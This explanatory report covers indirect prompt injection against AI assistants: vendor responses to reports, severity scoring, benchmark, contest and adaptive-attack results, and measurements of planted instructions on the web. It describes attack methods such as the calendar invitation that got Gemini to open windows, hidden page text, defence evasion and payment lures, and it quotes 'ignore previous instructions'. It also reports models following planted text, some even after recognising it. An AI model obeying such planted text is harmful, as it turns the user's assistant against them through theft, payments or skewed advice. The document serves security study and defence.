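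Anthropic's own decisions were inconsistent. It declined the report Forever filed on 23 July but accepted one that Noma Security, another company, filed the next day. KIberblick's *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* (2026), from a German site on AI security, describes the two reports as equivalent and adds that Anthropic didn't answer questions from The Register, a technology news site. Noma may have explained the impact better, or a different person may have assessed its report, so the verdict may have depended on something other than the flaw.

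The table shows where matters stood on 30 October, according to KIberblick and Help Net Security.

| Tool | Date of Forever's report | Vendor's response | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 27 July | No reply to Forever; told The Register it was working on a fix | Open |
| VS Code | 10 September | Declined | Open |
| Claude Desktop | 23 July | Declined, but accepted Noma's report | No public word on a fix |
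| Cursor | 10 September | No reply | Fixed on 1 October |
| GitHub Copilot | None before the fix | Found the flaw independently | Fixed on 13 October |

Cursor did not publish a security notice or say which version contained the fix. A vendor can fix a flaw without publicly calling it a vulnerability, or accept a report of one, such as Noma's, without saying when it will fix it. KIberblick points out that Forever's report is also advertising, because Forever sells monitoring for AI agents, but finds the technical evidence well documented.

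### A report that brought no repair

Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) describes an attack on Grok, xAI's assistant. If a user asked Grok to summarise a malicious web page, the attacker could steal the user's chat history without the user clicking anything. That would be Critical on Microsoft's scale. Adversa reported the attack to xAI in June, found on 19 August that it still worked, and published a day later without the working attack text. No fix by xAI has been publicly confirmed, and the only evidence that the flaw remained open in August is a test by Adversa, which sells security products for AI agents.

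Adversa AI also used the technique on Google's Gemini, where it produced content the model normally refuses to write. Google's reward programme wouldn't cover this attack because the user typed it, making it a direct injection used as a jailbreak. Even so, its success rate on Gemini fell sharply over the summer, though it still sometimes worked. Grok still had a flaw that most of the published rules would treat as serious, so whether a flaw qualifies for a reward is a poor guide to whether the company will fix it.

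### Attacks that work some of the time

OpenAI's 50% threshold has the practical advantage that engineers can usually reproduce an attack that meets it. If an attack works half the time, an engineer who tries it five times has about a 97% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. If it works 10% of the time, the chance is 41%, so the engineer could easily conclude that the report was wrong. The email attack that worked on ChatGPT in half of tests in 2025 would only just have met the threshold.

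The threshold is much less useful as a measure of danger. An attacker who emails 1,000 people with an injection that works 10% of the time can expect about 100 victims. OpenAI's announcement also doesn't specify how many attempts to measure the success rate over, which matters for attacks near the threshold. An attack with a true success rate of exactly 50% will succeed fewer than five times in ten attempts about 38% of the time.

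CVE and CVSS are public systems for describing flaws. A CVE number identifies a flaw, so that vendors, researchers and customers know they are discussing the same one. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-44470* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, shows what normally accompanies the number. It covers a conventional flaw in Claude Desktop for Windows and gives the type of weakness, its severity and the version that fixed it, which customers can compare with the version on their own computers.

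Customers can't do this when the vendor repairs an assistant on its own servers, as Microsoft did after EchoLeak. A CVE entry may also describe only one part of an attack, as ChatMate's does, so the model may still follow the planted instruction after the entry is marked as fixed.

CVSS scores a flaw's severity from 0 to 10 using a few standard questions. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-7574* (2026) estimates a score of 8.7 for another Claude Desktop flaw, also not an injection, and gives its rating for each question. The table compares those ratings with plausible ones for the invented attack on meeting notes, counting only the stolen data.

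| What CVSS 3.1 considers | Claude Desktop flaw | Invented injection |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker has to be | On the computer | Anywhere on the network |
| Complexity of the attack | Low | Low or high |
| Privileges the attacker needs | Low | None |
| Action by the victim | None | None, if asking for a summary doesn't count |
| Whether the harm spreads beyond the flawed component's authority | Yes | No |
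| Loss of confidentiality | High | High |
| Loss of integrity | High | None |
| Loss of availability | Low | None |

No line in the table records how often an attack succeeds. The closest is complexity, which has only two values. Under the standard, it is low if the attacker can expect repeatable success, and high if success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. An injection that works 30% of the time fits both descriptions. It fits "high" because the attacker can't control the model's random choices, and "low" because ten independent attempts have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

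The invented attack scores 7.5 (High) if its complexity is rated low and 5.9 (Medium) if its complexity is rated high. Two competent assessors could therefore put the same injection in different classes while agreeing on all the facts. Version 4.0 of the standard adds a question about attacks that may need several attempts because they depend on particular conditions, but it also allows only two answers. A customer would learn more from a published success rate, with the model's name and the number of attempts, than from either score.

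A score also depends on how the customer sets up the product. TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript* reports on a flaw that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. The flaw scored 7.7 with the default settings and 9.6 when the user had turned on automatic execution, which lets Claude act without asking for approval. Anthropic takes a different view of a similar setting in Claude Code. If a user lets the agent edit files automatically and other software then runs one of those files, Anthropic considers that the user's responsibility, not a vulnerability.

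## Why do security tests of assistants give such different results?

Recent versions of Google's Gemini model follow fewer than 1% of the planted instructions replayed from a public hacking contest. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, November 2026) cites that figure, but in the paper's own test, an automated attacker got Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant of seven models, to obey planted instructions in 34 of 100 scenarios.

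The two tests gave different results because they used different attacks, allowed different numbers of attempts and set the attacker different goals. A rival's bias can't explain the gap, since Kurakin and colleagues work for Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Results on other assistants differ for similar reasons, and some studies don't measure a success rate.

### Rating the harm from an invitation

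In a risk assessment, researchers rate how much harm an attack could do and how easily someone could carry it out. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) assessed Gemini's web and mobile apps and the version of Google Assistant that ran on Gemini. Testing on their own accounts, they demonstrated 14 attacks that an attacker could start with an email, a calendar invitation or a shared file.

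In one attack, Gemini opened the windows of an apartment because an attacker had put instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. Gemini read the title when the victim asked about the week's events. By design, its calendar component could not start the home-control component directly, but it passed the title to the central model, which could start any component. The instructions told the central model to wait until the victim said something like "thanks" before opening the windows.

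Nassi and colleagues adapted their scoring method from ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for the security of cars. They rate an attack's impact on the victim's money, daily life, safety and privacy, from negligible to critical, and keep the highest rating. They rate likelihood by averaging six scores between 0 and 3.

| Likelihood factor | What the window attack needs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | An ordinary laptop | 3 |
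| Expertise | A computing graduate's skills | 2 |
| Opportunity | Any time | 3 |
| Knowledge | The victim's email address | 2 |
| Preparation | Less than a day | 3 |
| Action by the victim | A common request, such as asking about meetings | 2 |

The average is 2.5, and an average of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely". The impact is critical, because someone could photograph the victim at home through the open window. A grid combines the likelihood and impact ratings into an overall risk, which is Critical for this attack. Deleting an event from the victim's calendar is just as likely under this method, but the victim can easily undo it, so its risk is Medium.

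Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats High or above. That is consistent with 11 out of 15 threats, and the 15 are presumably the 14 they demonstrated plus one from an earlier blog post.

The ratings are sensitive to small judgements. If preparing the window attack took a few days, its average would fall to 2.33 and its risk rating would fall to Very High. All but one of the attacks have the same likelihood rating, so the method mostly ranks them by harm. None of the six factors measures success rate, so an injection that worked once in twenty attempts would get the same likelihood rating as one that never failed.

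The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025. Google added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and classifiers that look for injections. The researchers estimated that mitigations could reduce the risk to between Very Low and Medium. In its statement, Google thanked them but called the techniques "theoretical", although they had filmed the attacks working on Google's own products. They reported no real victims. The results apply to Gemini as it was in early 2025.

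### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed benchmark measures how many attacks from a set list succeed. The most popular one for agents is AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It gives an agent ordinary tasks that require tools and puts an attacker's instructions in the output of one of those tools. Anyone can run the same tasks on a new model and compare it with older ones.

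Results depend heavily on which attack the testers choose. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) reports tests of several attacks on the same 949 AgentDojo cases. Against one model with no added defence, plain instructions succeeded 3.1% of the time, instructions presented as an important message 37.6%, and the paper's own attack 55.4%. In January 2025, US government evaluators similarly reported that new attacks raised the hijacking rate from 11% to 81%.

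Developers can also train models, deliberately or not, to resist widely used attacks. According to Kurakin and colleagues, the fixed attacks in early benchmarks had stopped working on the newest models by mid-2025. A score near zero on such a benchmark may therefore be weak evidence that a model can resist new attacks.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence. Ten of the defences deal with injection, and the other two mainly with jailbreaks. The researchers used a program that repeatedly writes attack texts, scores the results and uses the scores to write better ones. They also invited more than 500 people to write attacks by hand.

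AgentDojo's own attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting, which marks outside text, and the sandwich defence, which repeats the user's request. The adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. It also raised the success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, from 2% to 96%. Three of the four filters let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks, and the fourth let through 71%.

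Attacks on a defence called MELON show how attackers adapt. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, MELON raises an alarm, because something in the tool output must have prompted them. The automated attack got past MELON 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked. With that information, it generated text that had no harmful effect when the agent was only summarising, and the rate rose to 95%.

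Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, so they gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, for the filters, the filter's confidence scores. Few criminals would have both. The researchers warn against using their figures to rank the defences, and they still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. But their results show that a low attack success rate on a fixed benchmark is poor evidence that a defence will withstand an attacker who studies it.

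### Open competitions

Contests let many people attack the same systems, which brings in ideas that an automated search may miss. In a selected set of scenarios, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The human contestants collectively succeeded in every scenario, but that result counts hundreds of people as one attacker.

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) presents a public dataset from one of the first large contests on indirect injection, which Microsoft helped run. More than 800 contestants attacked an email assistant and could revise their messages as they went. The dataset contains more than 370,000 prompts.

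*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. About 62,000 attempts, or 3.4%, succeeded. When the organisers reran a selection of the attacks, a single query was enough to make a model break the rules in 20% to 60% of the test scenarios, depending on the model. With ten queries, the figure was close to 100% for most models. The 3.4% counts every attempt, including the failures, while the higher rates come only from attacks the organisers had selected.

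The testing company Gray Swan ran a later contest with AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The contestant controls the text of a marketing email and must make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

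Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages few real attackers would have. But each attack had only one turn to work, so an attacker might do better in a longer conversation.

Those models are now out of date. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026, and has started a three-week contest on agents as companies deploy them. Kurakin and colleagues think that human contestants are close to running out of attacks that work on the best models, especially Gemini.

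### What developers publish about their own models

Developers test models before release and publish some of the results in system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, reports improved resistance to injection in coding, computer use and browsing. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the main figures, which come from a benchmark based on Gray Swan's contest. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for the older Opus 4.8.

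Anthropic also published figures for its rivals. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that the benchmark uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios and replaced an older one that was no longer useful because Claude models did too well on it.

Opus 5 did even better in browser tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in any of Anthropic's 129 scenarios. If these were a random sample of everything a browser agent might meet, a true success rate for attacks of up to about 2.3% would still be consistent with that result, but Anthropic chose the scenarios, so they were not a random sample.

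Other developers publish less. VentureBeat compared documents from spring 2026 and found that OpenAI's model card for GPT-5.5 gave only one score, for known attacks on connected services, while Google's model card had no injection benchmark. Google has since published a security report on Gemini 4, which Kurakin and colleagues cite for the figure of less than 1%. A buyer comparing these documents would be looking at results from three different tests, one with an attacker allowed 15 attempts, one using a list of known attacks and one replaying old contest entries.

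### Testing ChatGPT from outside

Outside researchers can also run a black-box test, in which they attack a live product without access to the model's weights, the system prompt or the agent's design. Yang, Na and Choi ran one on ChatGPT and published it in May 2026 as *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection*.

In one test, ChatGPT was asked to summarise a web page that contained text hidden from human readers. After the page's ordinary content, the hidden text presented the user's request and everything up to that point as a worked example, so that the attacker's request looked like the real task. This attack succeeded in 121 of 168 attempts (72%). An older attack, which falsely states that the task is complete, succeeded in 4 of 136 (3%).

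In a separate demonstration, the researchers used a similar page to steal an invented birthday. The page sent ChatGPT to a second page, whose text was meant to overcome ChatGPT's safety training, and then to a web address that contained the birthday. The researchers' server recorded the request in February 2026.

The 72% rate covers only the first step, and Yang and colleagues give no rate for the complete theft. They also ran the two experiments on different models, ChatGPT 5.3 and 5.2, so combining the results wouldn't give an overall rate. The attacker had to guess how the user would word the request, all the tests were in Korean, and small changes in tone affected the results. When an attack failed, the researchers couldn't tell whether the model had ignored it or another safeguard had stopped it.

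### What each method can show

| Method | What it measures | Who usually runs it | Example | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Possible harm and ease of attack | Security researchers | Gemini, 2025: opening windows is a Critical risk | How often the attack works |
| Fixed benchmark | Resistance to listed attacks | Academics and developers | Spotlighting, 2025: as low as 1% success | Resistance to new attacks |
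| Adaptive attack | Whether a determined attacker can beat a defence | Researchers with ample computing power | Spotlighting, 2025: above 95% success | How often ordinary attackers would succeed |
| Open competition | What many people can find in a limited time | Testing companies, with developers and governments | Claude Opus 4.5, published in 2026: 0.5% of attempts | The rate of attacks in ordinary use |
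| Developer's report | Resistance of a new model or product in chosen tests | The developer | Claude Opus 5, July 2026: 0% in 129 browser scenarios | Results in settings the developer left out |
| Black-box test | Whether a stranger can attack the live product | Outside researchers | ChatGPT, May 2026: 121 of 168 attempts | Which safeguard failed |

### One attempt or a hundred

An attacker who fails can often try again. If each attempt has the same chance $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

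$$P(k)=1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has a chance of $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, of succeeding at least once. A developer can therefore truthfully report a 1% attack success rate for an assistant that a persistent attacker will probably compromise.

Real attempts aren't independent, partly because some targets are much harder than others. Suppose an attack always works in one scenario out of 100 and never works in the other 99. The average success rate is 1% after one attempt and still 1% after 100. When scenarios differ less, repeated attempts do raise the rate, but by less than they would if they were independent. The published figures for Claude models fit this pattern. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which reports on an older Gray Swan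 benchmark.

| Model | Success with one attempt | Number of attempts | Reported success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (2025) | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Opus 4.5 (2025) | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
| Opus 4.8 (2026) | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Opus 5 (2026) | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The formula overestimates the attacker's success every time, and the error is largest for 100 attempts. By then, the attacker has already succeeded in the easy scenarios, and most of the remaining attempts are on hard ones.

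Assistants resist fewer attacks when the attacker can learn from earlier successes. Kurakin and colleagues measured this by letting their attacker save successful strategies and apply them to later scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 150 attempts in 35% of scenarios when the attacker started each scenario without saved strategies, but it resisted in only 5% when the attacker could learn from earlier scenarios.

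Results also depend on whether the attacker varies the text. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) estimates that ten attempts on a very small open model (1.5 billion parameters) would succeed at least once 99.6% of the time if the prompts varied, and 93.6% of the time if the same prompt were repeated. The attempts in that experiment were close to independent, but such a small model is a poor guide to the ones in commercial assistants.

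### What counts as a success

Attack success rates can differ widely even for a single model, depending on what testers count and what they divide it by. The following figures are all for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025.

| What the testers counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Successful attempts, out of all attempts by contestants | 0.5% |
| Contest scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded | 35.1% |
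| Successful replays of attacks that had beaten at least one model | 2.5% |
| Strong attacks chosen by Gray Swan, one attempt | 4.7% |
| The same benchmark, up to 100 attempts | 63% |
| Adaptive attacks on a browser agent, model alone | 8.0% |
| Adaptive attacks on a browser agent, with improved safeguards | 1.4% |

The first three come from the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe. Most of the contestants' attempts failed, but they found a working attack in 13 of 37 scenarios (35.1%). The 0.5% is more useful to a company estimating how much trouble a random attempt would cause, and the 35.1% to one asking whether a determined group could make its agent do something specific.

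The last two rows show the difference between testing a model and testing a product. Anthropic tested its browser agent with the model alone and then with extra safeguards. The safeguards made more difference than the choice of model. Sonnet 4, an older and weaker model, let through 13.8% of attacks on its own but only 2.0% with the improved safeguards, far fewer than Opus 4.5 did without them.

Security tests also differ in what they count as a successful attack. In Gray Swan's contest, most attacks had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the assistant's answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its answer showed no sign of it in about 53% of those cases. The published attack success rate is therefore 8.5%, about half what it would have been without the second condition. In *Will the User Ever Know?*, the same condition reduces the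 strongest attack's success rate against one model from 55.4% to 36.0%.

A stricter definition of success, which counts an attack only if the user doesn't notice it, isn't always better. Hiding the attack matters if the user could still undo the damage, such as by restoring a deleted calendar event. The user gains much less from finding out after the assistant has sent a password to a stranger.

### Who chose the attacks and the tasks

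The difficulty of a benchmark built from old attacks depends on which model those attacks first beat. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on other models, those that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models in the contest, worked on Opus 4.5. A developer could therefore make a model look much safer by testing it on attacks collected from weak models.

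Training can also skew the results of replays, because Gray Swan gives developers the attacks that contestants used on their models to help them improve those models. If a developer trains its next model on those attacks, a low score on a replay may partly show that the model has learned those particular attacks. The contest's organisers try to avoid this by writing new scenarios for each round.

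The developers also helped design Gray Swan's scenarios and paid for part of the contest, and several of their employees are among the paper's authors. That could have made the scenarios easier for their models. But every model failed at least some of them, and the organisers hid the models' names from contestants, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

Test results can depend as much on the attacker's goal as on the attack. AgentDojo and Gray Swan mostly give the attacker a harmful goal, while Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless ones. In one of their scenarios, a user books a tutoring session and the planted text gets the agent to record a blood pressure reading. They argue that a model may refuse an obviously harmful request because it detects the danger, even though it already treats the planted text as instructions to follow. A harmless request tests only whether the model follows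 instructions from someone with no authority to give them, so the results shouldn't be read as rates of theft or damage.

### Reconciling the figures for Gemini

Researchers have used most of these methods on Gemini, so comparing its results can help explain the differences. In early 2025, Nassi and colleagues proved that attacks on the product were possible but did not measure how often they worked. In Gray Swan's contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least resistant of the 13 models, and contestants succeeded at least once in each of the 37 scenarios. When the organisers replayed selected attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. By October 2026, fewer than 1% of replayed contest attacks worked on recent Gemini models.

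Those three replay figures come from similar tests, so most of the improvement is probably real, although training on shared attacks may account for some of it. The figure of 34 scenarios out of 100 for Gemini 4 Argon comes from a different kind of test. Kurakin and colleagues had 16 AI agents, in eight teams, write attacks, see how Argon responded and share notes on what worked. The table shows how Argon did against two versions of this attacker.

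| Model running the attacker | Attempts allowed per scenario | Scenarios in which Argon obeyed, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 150 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 150 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 320 | 34 |

Argon would have had a perfect score if a weaker model had run the attacker. A stronger attacker raised the number of successes from 0 to 13, and more attempts raised it to 34. The remaining difference from the contest replays may come from the harmless goals, but no published test separates that effect from the others. Small differences between models in this study mean little, because two of its tables report different resistance for Gemini 3.6 Flash, 11% and 17%, against what appears to be the same attacker.

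Kurakin and colleagues also switched off the defences that Google places around the model, except in one smaller test of Gemini 3.6 Flash. In that test, an attacker running on the open model GLM-5.3 succeeded in only 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, compared with about 89% of scenarios in the main test, which ran without the defences. Google's defences probably explain part of the difference, but the smaller test also allowed 25 attempts instead of 150 and used harmful goals.

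An attack copied from an old contest is therefore very likely to fail against Gemini. An attacker who can test hundreds of versions and see the results has a much better chance, at least against the model alone. A stranger who sends one email usually can't see how the victim's assistant responds, but could practise on their own account, where Google's other defences would also be running. Kurakin and colleagues don't report how often their strongest attacker would beat Argon under those conditions.

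## How often does this happen outside research?

Researchers plant the text themselves in tests, so even an accurate success rate doesn't measure how often other people plant it outside research. Evidence about that comes from searches of the web, security companies' records and criminal forums. From weakest to strongest, it can show that planted text exists where an assistant might read it, that an assistant has read it, that the assistant has obeyed it, or that someone has been harmed. Press reports often treat evidence that planted text exists as evidence that an assistant obeyed it.

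### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

The largest public count is in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, April 2026). Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. This sample covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website or server). The researchers looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, mostly variations on a few patterns such as "ignore previous instructions". They also queried Censys and Shodan, two services that scan internet addresses directly and so find servers that no web page links to.

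A matching phrase is weak evidence of an injection, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same words. The researchers grouped similar matches, and two reviewers judged whether each text was an instruction to a machine. The exception was HTTP headers, the technical lines a server sends ahead of a page, where the researchers counted every match as genuine. They confirmed 15,387 of 31,206 matches, on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts.

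Only the Common Crawl results can show how common injections are, because the other two searches targeted them. Common Crawl contained 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000. The rate was lower among the 10,000 most popular sites, so an assistant that mostly visits well-known sites would encounter fewer injections. However, job boards and shops had elevated rates even near the top of the popularity ranking.

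In four out of five of these cases, the site's own operator had planted the text. Contributors, such as people posting job adverts, accounted for 17.6%, and users' comments for 1.8%, so few of the injections the search found came from strangers adding instructions to someone else's page. Across all three sources, about 87% of the injections were invisible to human visitors, and more than half of all injections were in headers, which browsers don't display.

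Many of the injections were old. Among pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection at that time. But that figure covers only pages that still had one in October 2025. It leaves out pages whose owners had removed the text by then, so it can make injections seem longer-lasting than they are. When the researchers revisited the pages in January 2026, about a third of the injections in ordinary page elements were gone.

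### What the instructions were for

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections by aim. Some have more than one aim, so the rows overlap.

| Aim | Injections | Hosts | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI that reads the page | 8,894 | 1,864 | Answer with random numbers |
| Protecting content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not train on this page |
| Exposing bots | 3,096 | 245 | Put a certain phrase in the job application |
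| Replacing the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 | Drop earlier instructions and do something else |
| Improving a reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Give only a positive review |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 | Reveal the system prompt |

Data theft, the aim of most of the attacks on Copilot, accounts for 13 of 15,387 cases. The researchers class disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive, but the two are hard to distinguish. Based on the totals in the table, at least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts must have had both kinds. A site owner who tells a scraper to return random numbers may just be protesting against AI companies that copy the site.

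The totals also include many copies, with 54 wordings accounting for 95% of the injections. One of them, an instruction to repeat a fixed phrase indefinitely, appears on 1,018 hosts, half of the total. Nearly the same number of hosts use a header called X-LLM, so a single operator or piece of software may be responsible for most of these copies.

### Whether models followed them

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether the injections work by taking 100 with different wordings and asking 13 models to summarise the pages they came from. Each model received each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 runs (1.6%).

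Models obeyed 3.9% of the time when they received plain text, 1.1% with either the page's HTML code or a structured snapshot of the rendered page, and 0.2% with the server's full response. Plain text removes the signs that a passage was hidden from human readers. The low rates for HTML and full responses make the models look safer than they are, because 20% to 26% of those runs ended in errors, mostly from overlong input. Small models reading plain text obeyed most often, at 8.0%. The two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini, obeyed in 5 of 800 runs and pointed out the injection in about a quarter. In six runs, a model recognised the planted instruction and followed it anyway.

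It is unknown how many of the 15,387 would work on a current assistant. The test covered models writing summaries, without the tools or safeguards of a finished product, and it did not include Claude or Gemini. It counted each wording once, no matter how many pages it appeared on, so 1.6% is not the share of all injections that would succeed. It also counted mild effects as successes, such as a summary written in German. Many injections would never reach the model if the assistant passed on only a page's text, because they are in the headers.

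### Scans by Google and Forcepoint

Google published its own scan of Common Crawl in the same month. Its engineers searched for common injection phrases, had Gemini judge whether each passage was out of place on its page, and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, requests to add context to AI summaries, attempts to promote a business, and traps for unwanted bots, including a page that never finishes loading. They also found a few attempts to steal data or delete a user's files. The data theft example they published came from a site owner running an experiment. They saw no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

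Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google takes this as a sign of growing interest, which is plausible. But it gives no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

AI News (2026) covered the scan with the claim that public web pages are "actively hijacking enterprise AI agents". Google's post describes instructions found in the text of web pages, but it doesn't report any company whose agent followed them.

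Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) covers Google's findings alongside those of Forcepoint, a security company that searched live websites and picked out ten injections to describe. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, one contained full instructions for sending $5,000 through PayPal. Forcepoint inferred from the exact amount and steps that whoever wrote it meant it for immediate use. The instructions are reasonable evidence of intent, but they don't show that any agent sent the money. Another injection asked for a secret API key and told the model not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking exercise, so it may have come from a practice site.

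Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, though Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and suspects organised tools. In *Fooling AI Agents*, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes more heavily disguised injections from its own records. Khodayari and colleagues note that neither Unit 42's report nor Google's post estimates how common injections are.

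### A site that charges agents

Security company Zscaler came closer to finding a victim. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* describes a website that claims to offer a programming library and was pushed up the search results. Human visitors see a request to buy a developer key. Hidden text gives AI agents instructions for paying a "license fee" of 0.0012 ether, a few dollars' worth of cryptocurrency. Zscaler suspects the attacker chose a small sum to stay within the spending limits of typical agents.

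In a sandbox, Zscaler tested whether an agent with a browser and a payment tool would pay a malicious site. The agent paid when running on four of the 26 models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers then checked the site author's real wallet. It had received some payments, but none for the amount the site requests, so there is no sign that any agent outside the sandbox paid.

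### Tools for sale

Reports in 2026 that criminals are building prompt injection tools are based on *Notes from Underground*, which the security company Proofpoint published in July. Proofpoint found people on closed forums developing and advertising such tools, and expects to see them used in calendar invitations and malicious adverts. Tarre (2026) covered the findings that month in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*. Underhill (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, adds that some services cost about $150 a month and produce malicious emails and PDFs, and that Proofpoint documented tests of a PDF meant to make an agent find and send spreadsheets. He also reports that several of the techniques were still experimental and that Proofpoint had not established that they were widely used.

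An advert shows that someone hopes to sell a tool, but it is weaker evidence that the tool works or has buyers. Counts of forum posts have the same limit. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026) reports that the security company Bitsight followed 16 underground forums from February to August 2026 and found that combined mentions of AI agents, indirect injection and the Model Context Protocol (a standard way of connecting models to tools) rose by 67%. Much of that rise may be unrelated to injection, because criminals also use agents for their own work. Discussion of AI in general grew by 45%, and jailbreaking remained the biggest topic.

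Some figures for attacks on agents measure a threat other than prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories* reports that the security company ESET found thousands of malicious AI tools in public repositories in the first half of 2026. Someone has to install such a tool, unlike an injection, which the assistant only has to read.

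### "Summarize with AI"

The clearest commercial use of injection comes from ordinary companies. Many websites now have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The Reprompt attack exploited the same feature. In 2026 Microsoft reported that some companies also use these prompts to tell the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source, or to cite it in future conversations. Microsoft calls this "AI Recommendation Poisoning".

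Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies were in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts put whole passages of advertising into the assistant's memory. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that generate the buttons and links. The tools' makers advertise them as a "growth hack" for getting AI assistants to cite a website.

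Microsoft counted the prompts it found, but not how many people clicked on them or how many memories an assistant saved as a result. It demonstrated a successful case with a made-up website, but says that results varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some earlier behaviour in Copilot. Its story of a finance chief who signs a large contract because of a poisoned recommendation is also invented. The number of companies doing this is probably higher than 31, because a search of email misses buttons on websites, where most readers would find them.

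None of these companies fits the usual picture of an attacker. They can't stay anonymous, because a company that wants recommendations has to name itself in the prompt. They don't steal data or break into any systems, and visitors choose to click. A company could argue that visitors can read the prompt in the link, and that asking an assistant to remember a website is much like asking a reader to bookmark it.

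The argument fails because someone who clicks "Summarize with AI" has agreed only to a summary, whereas someone who bookmarks a site knows they have done so. The company has no authority to decide what another person's assistant remembers, which makes this prompt injection by the ordinary definition. Microsoft compares it to adware, software that keeps showing advertisements its user never knowingly accepted. But such cases could become common without appearing in any count of attacks, because a security team that blocks known criminals' websites is unlikely to block a health service's blog, and a customer who gets slightly biased advice has no obvious loss to report.

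### How far each case goes

| Case | Planted | Read by a user's assistant | Obeyed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web measurement | Yes, 15,387 injections | Not observed | In 81 of 5,200 test runs | None shown |
| Google's and Forcepoint's scans | Yes | Not observed | Not observed | None shown |
| Zscaler's payment site | Yes | Not observed | By 4 of 26 models in a sandbox | None shown |
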